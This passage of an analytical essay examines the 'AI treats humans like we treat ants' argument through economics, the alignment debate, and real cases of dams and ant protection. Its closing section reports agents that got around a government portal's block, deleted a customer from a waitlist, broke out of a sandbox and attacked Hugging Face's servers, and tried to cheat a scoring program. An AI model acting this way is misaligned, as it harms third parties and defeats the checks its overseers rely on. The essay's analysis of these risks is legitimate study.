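Caplan saw no reason to think that rapid gains or very large differences in ability were plausible, and added that he would be grateful just to have self-driving cars within ten years. He also called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice, and humanity certainly isn't. He argued that Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and this scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist.

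Caplan could answer "Agree" and still doubt that anyone would build a powerful paperclip maker, because the statement only describes what one would do. But he may have agreed too quickly. A reader named John objected in the comments that the statement seems to imply that dangerous AIs would be easy to make by accident, in which case no malevolent government would be needed.

Yudkowsky also replied in the comments, asking Caplan to choose among three reasons for not worrying: a paperclip maker wouldn't be dangerous even if it were smarter than us; one of roughly human intelligence wouldn't be dangerous, and none would become much smarter; or nobody would build anything so un-nice except on purpose. Caplan's post suggests some mixture of the last two.

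Another commenter, Brian, questioned the opportunity cost itself, arguing that dark matter would yield more atoms and energy than people would. That would be a good reply if the AI could harvest only one of them, but an AI that could harvest both would still give up something by leaving people alone.

### What the image takes for granted

Neither the dam example nor the atoms sentence includes an argument for its own premises. Three of them do most of the work.

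- The AI has great power. Ants can't raise the cost of flooding them, but a village with lawyers might add 2 to the cost of any water level that drowned it, and a builder who cared nothing for the villagers would then stop below 9. People could restrain an indifferent AI in the same way for as long as they could make harming them expensive.
- Its goal is never satisfied. The paperclip maker always wants another unit of matter. If it wanted only 45 paperclips, it could leave people alone at no cost, although it might still use their atoms to make more certain of reaching 45.
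- It gives people zero weight. This makes the size of the cost irrelevant, so that 0.005 is as fatal as 12.5. With even slight concern for people, the size matters again, and the argument has to show that sparing them would be expensive.

The dam example doesn't need an insatiable goal, because the nest floods even though the builder stops at 10. But a builder who stops there destroys only the nests below the waterline. The argument extends from one flooded valley to the end of humanity only if the builder keeps wanting more dams.

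## Would a more powerful party trade with people or spare them?

An AI that gave people's welfare no weight might still keep them alive if they were useful to it. People who doubt this often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, agrees in her essay *We Don't Trade With Ants* that we don't, but thinks most people are wrong about why.

### What ants could do for five dollars

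The usual explanation for why people don't trade with ants is that ants have nothing we want, and that we could take it if they did. Grace replies that this treats trade as a swap of things that already exist. We could seize a colony's dirt and crumbs, but the valuable thing ants could offer is work, which we can't get by killing them. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, dig a tunnel for a garden pipe, or check for smoke inside a wall.

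Grace also estimates what the ants would charge. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs about $3 if the ants accept sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. To see what the money would buy, she considers a colony of meat ants that clears the carcass of a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial) in three weeks, moving about 70 grams a day. She guesses that only about 50 grams of crumbs fall on the floor of a small cafeteria, and a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

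By these rough figures, the ants would eat 2 kilograms of sugar to remove 50 grams of crumbs. But sugar is cheap, and sweeping floors is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over us.

Grace thinks we don't hire ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell them what we want or offer anything in return, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. With even a little communication, we could offer the ants in a kitchen a plate of honey in the garden if they left at once. They would survive and we would be rid of them. AI can already talk to us, so this obstacle would not apply.

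Communication would also change the dam example, because a builder who could warn the ants wouldn't have to move the nest. The ants could walk uphill themselves. A warning wouldn't protect people from resource harm, because they can't escape it by moving.

Grace may overstate the need for communication, since people don't have to negotiate with an animal that already does what they want. Her own list of ants' abilities mentions that people have used ants against agricultural pests since about the year 400, presumably without negotiating.

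She also concedes that AI may eventually do everything that people can, whereas ants can do many things that we can't. At that point, she writes, we would be less useful to AI than ants could be to us if they could communicate. She adds that this needn't happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and that people might keep some niche uses "for a while". Even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way, but that offer has value only if removing the creature by force would be harder than making a deal.

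### When trade beats theft

Economists have a standard reason to expect trade even when one party is worse at everything. Under David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, both can gain if each concentrates on what it gives up least to produce. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a 2024 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries.

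| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to supply itself with 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours to do so with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the time Freedonia takes to make one hotdog, it could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 buns in the time it takes to make a hotdog itself. If Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, or two buns per hotdog, both countries save time.

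In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) applies this to an AI that wants zinc for paperclips. Even if the AI could produce zinc better than people can, its computing power might be more valuable when used for interstellar engineering, so it would do better to leave zinc production to people.

Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic leaves out the resources needed to keep the Sylvanian workers alive. Suppose a person's work is worth 3 a day to an AI, but the land and sunlight that keep the person alive would be worth 5. If the AI has to leave the person those resources, it still gains by buying the work. If it can take them, it gains 2 more by doing so and letting the person starve. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay.

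*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a LessWrong post, argues that horses didn't benefit because they were owned. Countries in Ricardo's model can refuse a bad trade and supply themselves, whereas horses never agreed to trade and couldn't opt out. The post also corrects Yudkowsky's claim about European colonists. Ricardo's model implies that Europe could have grown richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, but not that taking the land would have been less profitable. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly concludes that people who already have protection can expect an AI to trade with them, but that the prospect of trade doesn't protect anyone else.

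People who live on their wages could starve even if their property is secure. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, explains how. If AIs can do every job and multiply quickly while the supply of land and energy stays fixed, each extra worker eventually adds less output, which pushes wages down. Land may also become more valuable for computers than for crops, which would make food expensive. In an economy of humans, starvation would shrink the workforce until wages recovered. But AI workers don't eat, so wages could fall to the cost of running one.

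The Epoch AI article puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. These are guesses, and the article also describes forces that could keep wages up, such as rapid innovation and customers who prefer to deal with humans. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) shows how people might keep their jobs but earn much less. In one of its simulations, all fourteen people stay employed after AI firms enter the market, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90. In an example with AI that is superhuman at the tasks, specialists earn 0.39.

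Maxwell Tabarrok's *What About The Horses?* (2025) responds to readers who thought people might become obsolete, as horses did. His earlier post, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, argues that people differ enough from AIs to specialise and trade with them, and that people will control the wealth AI creates. Control of the wealth would matter more than trade, since someone with a large enough share could live without a wage. But that argument rests on the assumption that AIs would respect people's property, and the builder in the anthill image doesn't respect the property of the ants.

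Thompson tries to avoid that assumption. His AI gives human welfare zero weight and will steal whenever it benefits from stealing. If governments can punish it, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating the theft, it will buy zinc instead of stealing it. (Laws that protect animals can restrain builders in a similar way.) If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory, which gives the AI a reason to take less.

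If the AI has no rivals, its best plan depends on how patient it is. Suppose that stealing everything brings in 10 this year but only 2 in every later year, because people stop producing what they can't keep, while a tax brings in 6 every year. The tax is at least as good for any AI that values income next year at least half as much as the same income this year. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers recommend as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more predatory.

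Even an AI with only one chance to steal might not get much. People could produce just enough to live on, so the AI would have to pay in advance for more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI or escape to a rival, and the AI is short-sighted.

This is less comforting than it sounds, partly because an outcome that Thompson counts as avoiding catastrophe could still include slavery. He says the same reasoning would lead an AI that enslaved people to leave them enough to stay productive. The model also gives the AI no way to replace people. If it could clear them off their land and run machines there that brought in 8 a year, it would earn more than the tax of 6. Patience would then make people less safe, because a patient AI would spend more up front to build the machines. Thompson's AI has the reason a king had to keep his peasants alive only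 as long as it, like the king, can't replace people with something better.

### Servants and bees

Stock, the biophysicist who doubts the doomsday scenarios, thinks AI does need us. In his 2026 book he asks why any superintelligence "with half a brain" would want to get rid of people who are so useful and cost so little. He says we are building its power stations and chip factories and digging up its rare earth minerals, often at the expense of our families and friends. He imagines a middling AI deciding to make us its minions by convincing us that it is serving us, then says we already behave as if this had happened.

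He also sees little for people and AI to fight over, because people live in a thin, wet film on the Earth's surface, while AI would do better in the cold vacuum of space, which is dry and has almost unlimited room.

Stock is right that AI companies depend on human labour now, but his own account of how an AI might get rid of us shows how that dependence could end. The AI waits a hundred years while we train robots to run the factories and do everything else people do, then switches itself off, and the world goes dark. By then it would no longer need servants to build its power stations.

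The abundance of resources in space would not protect the Earth from an indifferent AI either, because the AI could use both. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us* that such an AI might not have to touch us to kill us, because we would freeze if it used up the Sun's light.

A more hopeful comparison puts people in the place of bees. Bees sting, and we are far more powerful, yet we protect them because they pollinate our crops. A bee worrying about humans 12,000 years ago could not have guessed that farming would make it valuable. People might likewise prove useful to AI in ways nobody can foresee. Bees also don't need the communication that Grace thinks ants need, because they pollinate anyway.

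The comparison is a good reason not to be certain of extinction. But a bee's usefulness protects it only until something else does the job better. If a cheap machine pollinated crops more reliably, farmers would have less reason to keep hives. Soares makes the same argument about cows, whose numbers may fall sharply if people learn to grow meat in labs. He writes that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange our atoms into "an even better trading partner", or into a drone that works without payment.

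Bees also don't build rivals to us, whereas Soares argues that people who had made one superintelligence might make another. That, he says, would give the first a reason to kill them even if it didn't want their atoms. One commenter on his post replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human using far less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, the AI could spare the resources to let us live, but it would still need some reason to use them that way.

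### A very small amount of care

Soares notes that many horses are still alive because some people like them. An AI that liked having people around might keep us too, even if we were useless. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who helped develop a way to train AI using human feedback, thinks it would need to like us only very slightly to do so.

In a long comment on Soares's post, Christiano complained that Soares never said how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. His own guess was between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources available to it. He thought sparing us would mainly delay the AI, because the fastest possible industrial growth would wreck the human habitat, and that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. The AI would need to give us only a tiny weight to spare us, like the builder with a nest just below the waterline.

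Christiano thinks such a weight is quite likely. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy, and there are many ways it could end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it. But it might also end up slightly disliking us, and because so little is at stake for the AI, a faint preference either way could decide whether we live.

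He still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, mostly for reasons that could apply even if AIs cared a little about people. AIs at war with each other might be unable to risk even a few days' delay. A weak AI might kill people because it had no gentler way to win. Or an AI might have some particular use for the Earth, such as turning it into a giant data centre. In the anthill image, the builder might care a little about the ants and still flood them to finish before a competitor.

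Soares replied that his post was about what a completely indifferent AI would do, and that showing AIs will be indifferent takes a further argument. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but worried that what it cared about might not be us. People who decided to preserve a wilderness might change it deeply, for example to stop its animals from suffering. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way might end up with a facsimile.

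Christiano has answered this kind of worry elsewhere by saying that a helper would normally try something else if it noticed that the creatures hated its help. That seems right for a helper that cares what the creatures want. But an AI could care about having something human-like around without caring what actual humans think, much as people who breed pugs can care about dogs without considering what the dogs would want.

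In the 2024 essay, Yudkowsky considers a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap to light the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sunlight. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's wealth, about $170 billion, would be $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky argues that trading for the sunlight wouldn't work either, just as you couldn't sell Arnault an Oreo for $77 when he can buy one for less elsewhere.

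Some of Yudkowsky's readers hoped that an AI might not want that much sunlight. He answers that if an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that built it would call it a failure and build another. The pressure to make more profitable AIs would continue until one wanted more.

The Arnault comparison shows that being rich doesn't make anyone generous, and Yudkowsky says he means nothing more by it. He allows that Arnault might spend $77 on something he wanted. He also concedes that an AI that cared about us could keep us alive with very little energy, since 100 watts for each person is only 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So he and Christiano agree that sparing us would take very few resources, but disagree about whether the AI would want to.

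Yudkowsky's essay offers only a brief argument on that point. Even if Arnault gave away his fortune in random gifts of $77, he would run out before making three billion of them, and there are far more than three billion things he could spend $77 on. This would be convincing if an AI's small concerns were scattered at random over everything imaginable. Christiano argues that we wouldn't be a random target, because the AI would have come from us and dealt with us. His argument makes near-certainty of extinction hard to defend, but it doesn't establish how likely survival is. Experiments couldn't settle the matter, because none could detect a concern that accounted for a trillionth of an AI's choices.

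### People who work for ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on the ethics of AI, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether an AI that cares about people a great deal and does its best to serve them could succeed. He reverses the anthill image by imagining that ants have somehow given humans the goal of serving them. He writes seven short memoirs by these humans, each serving the ants under a different arrangement. By alignment he means doing what the ants would want by their own concepts, not what a human thinks is good for an ant.

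In one memoir, humans discover that a fungus is killing the colonies. They may study whatever they like, but they may act only in ways that ants can recognise. There is a good reason for this rule, since humans with more freedom might breed anteaters and release them beside the nests for the satisfaction of spearing them in the ants' defence. When the humans find an infected ant, they steer it away from the colony and keep the others from following. They could develop a treatment, but the rule forbids it because no ant could understand what they were doing, and many of the colonies collapse.

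In the last memoir, the humans are free to act, but they have to work out what the ants would want if the ants understood what humans understand. They gave up asking the ants long ago. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences interprets the evidence and has decided, after some controversy, that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. Time would pass more slowly for the travellers, so they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. The narrator, "a lowly ant spaceship engineer", is building the ship. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood the options would be a different kind of creature.

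This is a problem for Grace's optimism about communication. "Go over there and we won't kill you" may be enough for a simple bargain, but not for asking ants about relativity. The same problem also limits Christiano's reply to Soares, since a helper can't check whether we would welcome a plan we can't understand.

Conitzer's argument is stronger about controlling the future than about surviving it. A builder who cared about ants would know without a Council that they don't want to drown. The ants with the fungus could have benefited from treatment without understanding it, but they died because the rule that protected them from anteater farms also prohibited medicine. Without the rule, they would have had to trust the humans' judgement, and most people who work on alignment hope to keep more control than that.

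Conitzer considers whether we might differ from the ants because we have language and science and could, with enough help, learn to follow a superintelligence's thinking. He sees no grounds for confidence in this, and notes that after a century people still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum physics. He suspects that many alignment researchers are really thinking of more modest systems, such as an AI that is faster than us or better at engineering but that we could still understand. He regards their work as important for those systems, which could also threaten our existence.

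Conitzer thinks that if an AI really is to us as we are to ants, much depends on whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence would probably be better than we are at finding them, and we might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But he adds in a footnote that the right thing might turn out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

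## What dam and road builders do about ants and other animals

Every version of the anthill image depends on the assumption that human builders do not stop for ants. That is usually true, but some builders have had to stop for a nest, and a small fish once delayed a nearly finished dam for years. These exceptions show what it took to make a builder stop.

### Below and above the waterline

The ant *Myrmica scabrinodis*, which nests underground in wet meadows, can survive a flood for days on air trapped in its galleries, until too much carbon dioxide builds up. Močilar, Jerina and Verovnik (2023), in *Impact of Long-Term Floods on Spatial Dynamics of Myrmica scabrinodis*, set 160 traps on 32 Slovenian meadows with different histories of flooding. They concluded that the ants can survive about three days of flooding and start to disappear if it lasts longer. Once the water has gone, ants from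 higher ground spread back about 29 metres a year.

The black garden ant seems much hardier. In 2013 the river Saale flooded a grassland experiment in Jena, Germany, and covered its 80 plots for 4 to 24 days. For *High Survival of Lasius niger during Summer Flooding in a European Grassland* (2016), Hertzog, Ebeling and colleagues put out tuna and honey about five weeks after the water had gone. Ants came to the bait on 85% of the plots, the same share as in 2006, and the researchers argue that the ants had too little time to move back in from dry land.

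A reservoir floods land permanently, so neither species could wait for the water to recede. The ants' best hope is to leave. Kolay and Annagiri (2015), in *Dual response to nest flooding during monsoon in an Indian ant*, found that one species abandons flooded nests and moves to shelters on higher ground. Large reservoirs fill slowly, so some colonies near the edge of Hawking's valley might escape without any warning from the builder. The Jena ants had even benefited from a hydroelectric dam, which regulates the Saale so that their meadow rarely floods.

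Dams can also help the ants left above the water. Lago Guri, a hydroelectric lake in Venezuela, turned hilltops into islands, many of them too small to support predators. In a 2001 paper in *Science*, John Terborgh of Duke University and colleagues compared the animals on these islands with those on the mainland. According to Scientific American's *Study Suggests Predators Are Vital to Health of Ecosystems*, some of the islands had 10 times more iguanas, 35 times more rodents and 100 times more leafcutter ants. Terborgh attributed this to the lack of predators, which normally keep these animals scarce. The leafcutters' main predators are armadillos, and without them far more colonies could survive.

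A later study at Balbina, a dam in the Brazilian Amazon, found a similar pattern but a different cause. The reservoir flooded 312,900 hectares of forest and left 3,546 islands. Palmeirim, Benchimol and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers of leafcutter ant populations and their inter-trophic relationships*, searched 34 of the islands and three mainland sites for leafcutter nests. They found nests at only 14 of the 37 sites, and the ants were more likely to be absent from smaller islands. On the small islands that had leafcutters, colonies were more densely packed. Armadillos were also more common there, so a lack of armadillos could not explain the crowding. The researchers attribute it to gaps in the canopy and to pioneer trees, which grow on disturbed ground and which leafcutters like to eat.

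Larger animals at Balbina did much worse. *Widespread Forest Vertebrate Extinctions Induced by a Mega Hydroelectric Dam* estimates that about 70% of medium and large vertebrate populations within the reservoir died out over 26 years. Only 25 of the islands kept at least 80% of their species.

The dam example is accurate for nests below the waterline but leaves out what happens above it. The same dam can drown one colony, remove another's predators and leave a third on an island too small for it. The builder intends none of these effects, and what happens to each colony depends largely on where it lives.

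Builders sometimes flood nests even when they know ants live there. *Dataset of long-term monitoring of ground-dwelling ants* (Fernandes and de Souza, 2018) describes a survey around the Santo Antônio dam, also in Brazil. Researchers started sampling before the reservoir filled and continued afterwards, identifying more than 300 kinds of ants.

### The fish that stopped a dam

The best-known case of an animal stopping a builder is the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, had been building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River for several years when the biologist David Etnier found the fish there in 1973. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act that December. Opponents of the dam then had a new argument, and they sued.

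In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not finish the dam, although it was almost complete and Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". The law prohibited federal agencies from destroying the habitat that the fish needed, without requiring the TVA to care about the fish or weigh its survival against electricity.

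The victory did not last. Congress set up a committee of senior officials with the power to grant exemptions, and in January 1979 the committee unanimously refused one to Tellico, largely because the dam was not worth the cost of finishing. Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who had argued for the fish, still cited that economic finding decades later to Montana Public Radio. But later in 1979 Congress exempted the dam through a rider to a spending bill, which President Jimmy Carter signed, as Yale Scientific's *Little Fish, Big Dam* (2025) recounts. The TVA closed the dam's gates in November 1979.

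This complicates the idea that a powerful party will spare a weaker one if it gives up little by doing so. The committee concluded that leaving the dam unfinished would have saved money, but the dam's supporters in Congress had enough votes to get it finished, and the river was flooded anyway.

The dam destroyed the snail darters' home in the Little Tennessee, but the species survived elsewhere. The TVA had released some of the fish in other rivers, and between 1973 and 1983 biologists found more natural populations. The government took the snail darter off the list of threatened species in 2022.

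Biologists now doubt that the snail darter was ever a separate species. *Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon* (2025) compared the fish's genes and anatomy with those of its relatives and concluded that it is a population of the stargazing darter, which scientists described in 1886. Thomas Near, a senior author of the study, offended Plater by suggesting that people sometimes declare an animal a distinct species to help conserve something.

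Legal Planet's *What Is a Species* (2025) points out that the Endangered Species Act can also protect a subspecies or a distinct population, so the finding might not have changed the ruling on the fish. But the Act now protects distinct populations only of vertebrates, so a population of ants in the same valley could qualify only if it belonged to an endangered species or subspecies.

Whatever Etnier's motives were, Near's suggestion draws attention to the other aims of the darter's defenders, many of whom also wanted to save the river and the farms beside it. The dam threatened other species too, but the darter offered the best legal case, according to Defector's *This Week In Maligned Little Fish*. The fish benefited because its interests happened to match those of its defenders.

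### How to move an anthill

German law specially protects the country's native mound-building wood ants. Berger (2024), in *Die fabelhafte Welt der Waldameisen*, a presentation for the railway company Deutsche Bahn, explains how this can affect builders. If wood ants move into a building, for example, the owner needs an exemption from species protection law before anyone can relocate them. A certified ant warden must carry out or supervise the move. The warden's team digs out the nest, transports it and puts down a ring of sugar at the new site. The team must take a queen, or the colony will die.

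Builders are supposed to look for ant nests before they start. Under guidance from Schwandorf, in Bavaria, they should walk the entire site and map and mark the colonies, since a machine can easily crush a nest hidden under snow. The nests cannot be moved in winter, so a builder who finds one in autumn has to work around it until spring.

In practice the protection is patchy. Landkreis Augsburg's *Jahresbericht 2023*, a report on the work of ant wardens in another part of Bavaria, indicates that most building projects don't survey for ants. Railway projects with an approved landscape plan have to consider wood ants only under the general rules on offsetting damage to nature. Even when a nest is moved, the colony may still die, and solid figures on how many survive are hard to find.

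The law can still delay a developer. In July 2025 the Groth Group, which was preparing to build 2,500 flats at Lichterfelde-Süd in Berlin, found a wood ants' nest under brambles and hops. The company had already moved 993 sand lizards from the site, according to BERLINboxx's *Ameisennest blockiert Neubausiedlung* (2025). It asked to move the ants too, but the local authority refused. Nests may be moved only between mid-March and mid-May, so that the colony has time to prepare its new home for winter, according to The Berliner's *Construction of 2,500 Berlin apartments blocked… by ants?* This is nearly the reverse of Hawking's example, since the builder wanted to save the nest by moving it and the authority made the builder wait for the ants' sake.

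The following March, Schmeichel (2026) blamed the nest for Groth's decision to sell the project and complained in *Wenn Ameisen das Bautempo bestimmen* that ants counted for more than people in Berlin. Schmeichel publishes a business magazine and was arguing for faster building. He reported that species protection was an issue in 17 of the city's housing projects and was delaying 11 of them.

The city's government gave a calmer account in April, in reply to questions from two members of the Berlin parliament (Brychcy and Zillich, 2026, *Nach Teilrückzug des Investors*). It wrote that the developer and the district had dealt with the nest together, that a single anthill was no obstacle to the whole project, and that work was on schedule. It did not know why Groth had largely withdrawn. The nest caused a dispute, but the evidence that it drove the developer away is weak. The plans to build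 flats on the ants' land haven't changed.

The ants are protected partly because they are useful. *Die Roten Waldameisen* (Wermelinger, Düggelin and colleagues, 2019) explains that Switzerland protected red wood ants in 1966, before any other group of insects, because of their important role in forests. Berger says a colony of the species found in Berlin can kill up to 100,000 animals a day, including bark beetles, which damage trees.

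People treat ants they regard as pests very differently, harming them deliberately rather than through indifference. The German town of Kehl has been fighting *Tapinoma magnum*, an invasive species, since before 2024. Slides published by the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, show that the town paid about €20,000 for eight treatments with hot foam, which achieved little. It then spent about €50,000 on its own hot-water machine and began flushing out nests at least once a week.

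### Tesla's ants

In February 2020, less than two years after Musk said "goodbye, anthill" in a documentary, his company Tesla began clearing 92 hectares of forest at Grünheide, near Berlin, for its first European car factory. *Bats, birds and ants evicted for new Tesla plant near Berlin* (The Local, 2020), which drew on German newspapers, reported that Tesla had to relocate forest ants, reptiles and five bats. Workers would dig out numerous ant colonies with shovels and small diggers. Clean Energy Wire reported that Tesla's published list of measures included resettling the ants, providing 400 birdhouses and planting three trees for every one felled.

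These reports describe a plan and appeared as the felling began, so they cannot show how many colonies Tesla moved or whether the ants survived. But they do not fit well with the road version, in which the builders give the nest no further thought, because Tesla's planners considered the nest at least enough to list it.

Musk could fairly answer that the ants had to leave either way, since the law could make Tesla pay to move them but did not let them stay. DW's *Tesla can cut down German forest for 'gigafactory'* (2020) reported that environmental groups trying to stop the felling lost an appeal on 14 February. Two days later a higher court ordered Tesla to stop, according to an update in CarSifu's *Ants, bats and birds evicted for new German Tesla plant*, but the pause was brief and the factory opened in 2022.

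### Why there are still so many ants

A common objection to the anthill image is that ants are doing very well. People have been building on their land for thousands of years, yet the Bavarian conservation academy's *Tiere live* calls ants one of the most successful animal families in the world. Scientists have described more than 12,500 species and think there may be about 22,000. If a superintelligence treated people as we treat ants, perhaps most of us would hardly notice.

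The dam in Hawking's example would destroy the ant colony in the valley, but human building as a whole has not wiped out ants. The question is whether a powerful AI's projects would affect humanity as that dam affects the colony or as all human building affects ants.

Ants have survived all that building partly because they need very little. A colony can live in a strip of grass beside a car park. There are also thousands of species with different needs, so a project that wipes out one doesn't wipe out the others. People are a single species and need farmland, fresh water and a fairly narrow range of temperatures. An AI could kill most of us without covering the whole planet with machinery, because spoiling the harvests might be enough.

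A flood can be much worse for an animal with narrow needs, such as the scarce large blue, a butterfly in the Slovenian meadows. Its caterpillars feed on one species of plant, then ants carry them into their nest, where the caterpillars eat the ants' young. In that area they depend on a single ant species. In autumn 2010 a flood lasted up to 29 days in places and killed ant colonies. The butterfly population fell sharply and has never returned to its former size. Močilar and colleagues think the loss of the ants was probably the cause. People are less specialised than this butterfly, but we depend on many other species and on machinery.

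Builders have also wiped out species without meaning to. The Xerces blue, another butterfly, lived on sand dunes in San Francisco and disappeared in the early 1940s as the city spread over them.

Counting species also leaves out what happens to individuals. After flooding the forest at Balbina, Brazil created a reserve of 942,786 hectares in the area, about three times the size of the flooded forest. The reserve helped the species that lived there, but not the animals that had already drowned. An AI could likewise kill all but a few million people and keep the survivors in a comfortable reserve, which someone who argues that ants are thriving would have to count as a success.

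### Who spoke for the animals

In every case where a builder accommodated an animal, other people forced it to or were ready to. The Supreme Court stopped the TVA, and Groth waited for the local authority. Tesla may have been willing to help the ants, and a state minister praised it for approaching conservationists early, but it was building in a country that protects wood ants by law. None of these cases shows what a builder would do if it answered to nobody.

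The animals' only contribution to their own defence was being rare or useful. Their advocates were people, who could read the statute, speak to a judge and vote. A person who speaks up for ants is as powerful as the builder, or is backed by a government that is more powerful. People facing a superintelligence would need an advocate that it could not ignore. Once courts could no longer control it, that advocate would have to be another AI that was strong enough to help and cared enough to try.

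It helped the wood ants that their nests are easy to move. A few people can move one in a day, and Berger says that wardens usually train at weekend seminars, so even a small penalty is enough to protect the nests. But the little effort required did not protect the ants before there was a law, and it still doesn't protect nests on sites that nobody surveys. Builders' behavior therefore gives us no reason to expect an AI to spare people just because doing so would be easy.

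Unlike the animals in these cases, people can make rules before the builder arrives. The Endangered Species Act came into force when the Tellico Dam was already under construction, and by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Congress had a nearly finished dam to defend. The Berlin ants were found in July, too late in the year to move them. A law on AI could take effect before anyone builds a superintelligence, and the people it protects could help write it. Someone would still have to be able to enforce it afterwards and stop a later legislature, or the AI itself, from adding an exemption.

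## What the conduct of AI agents in 2025 and 2026 shows

In 2026 AI agents harmed strangers while carrying out tasks, so people could start to check whether agents behave like the dam builder who floods an anthill. Earlier evidence came largely from staged tests, and Uuk and colleagues warned that the results might not hold outside them.

One small case comes close to the anthill image. In August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government security agency, commented that the removal achieved the user's task in a way the user had not explicitly approved. Nothing suggests that the assistant was hostile to the customer. But removing the customer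 helped to get the booking, whereas a dam builder gains nothing from drowning ants, so the case is closer to resource harm than to by-product harm.

A more serious case began on 18 June, when OpenAI's research team was testing an agent by having it research public spending on medicine. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics blocked the agent from some of the information. The agent got around the block, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The government said the agent had not reached anyone's medical data. NDTV Profit's *'Utterly Unacceptable'* reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the files weren't especially sensitive. OpenAI said its models had taken "actions we did not intend".

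The ants in Hawking's valley never object to the dam, but the agent met a refusal from the portal and treated it as an obstacle. This shows that the agent gave the refusal less weight than the task, but too few details are public to tell whether it gave the refusal any weight at all. Investigators know far more about what the agents were thinking in the breach that OpenAI disclosed in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

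In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in one program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent was told that any other method would fail. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, but it meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them found a way onto the internet and a place to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

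METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of the agents' motives. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. For 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, they had an AI model label each agent's apparent reason or reasons for joining.

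| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting at the program that scored the test, or information about it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
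| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels closely, but none of the reasons they give is a wish to hurt Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve" the test. In the terms used for the dam, though, this was mild resource harm, because the agents broke in to get something they thought Hugging Face had. The harm was mild partly because a company keeps its files when somebody copies them, whereas taking people's atoms would kill them.

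Investigators disagree somewhat about what the agents were trying to do. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's own conclusion that the agent was trying to cheat on the test and thought Hugging Face might host the solutions. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. They had already found a way to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would check how they got them.

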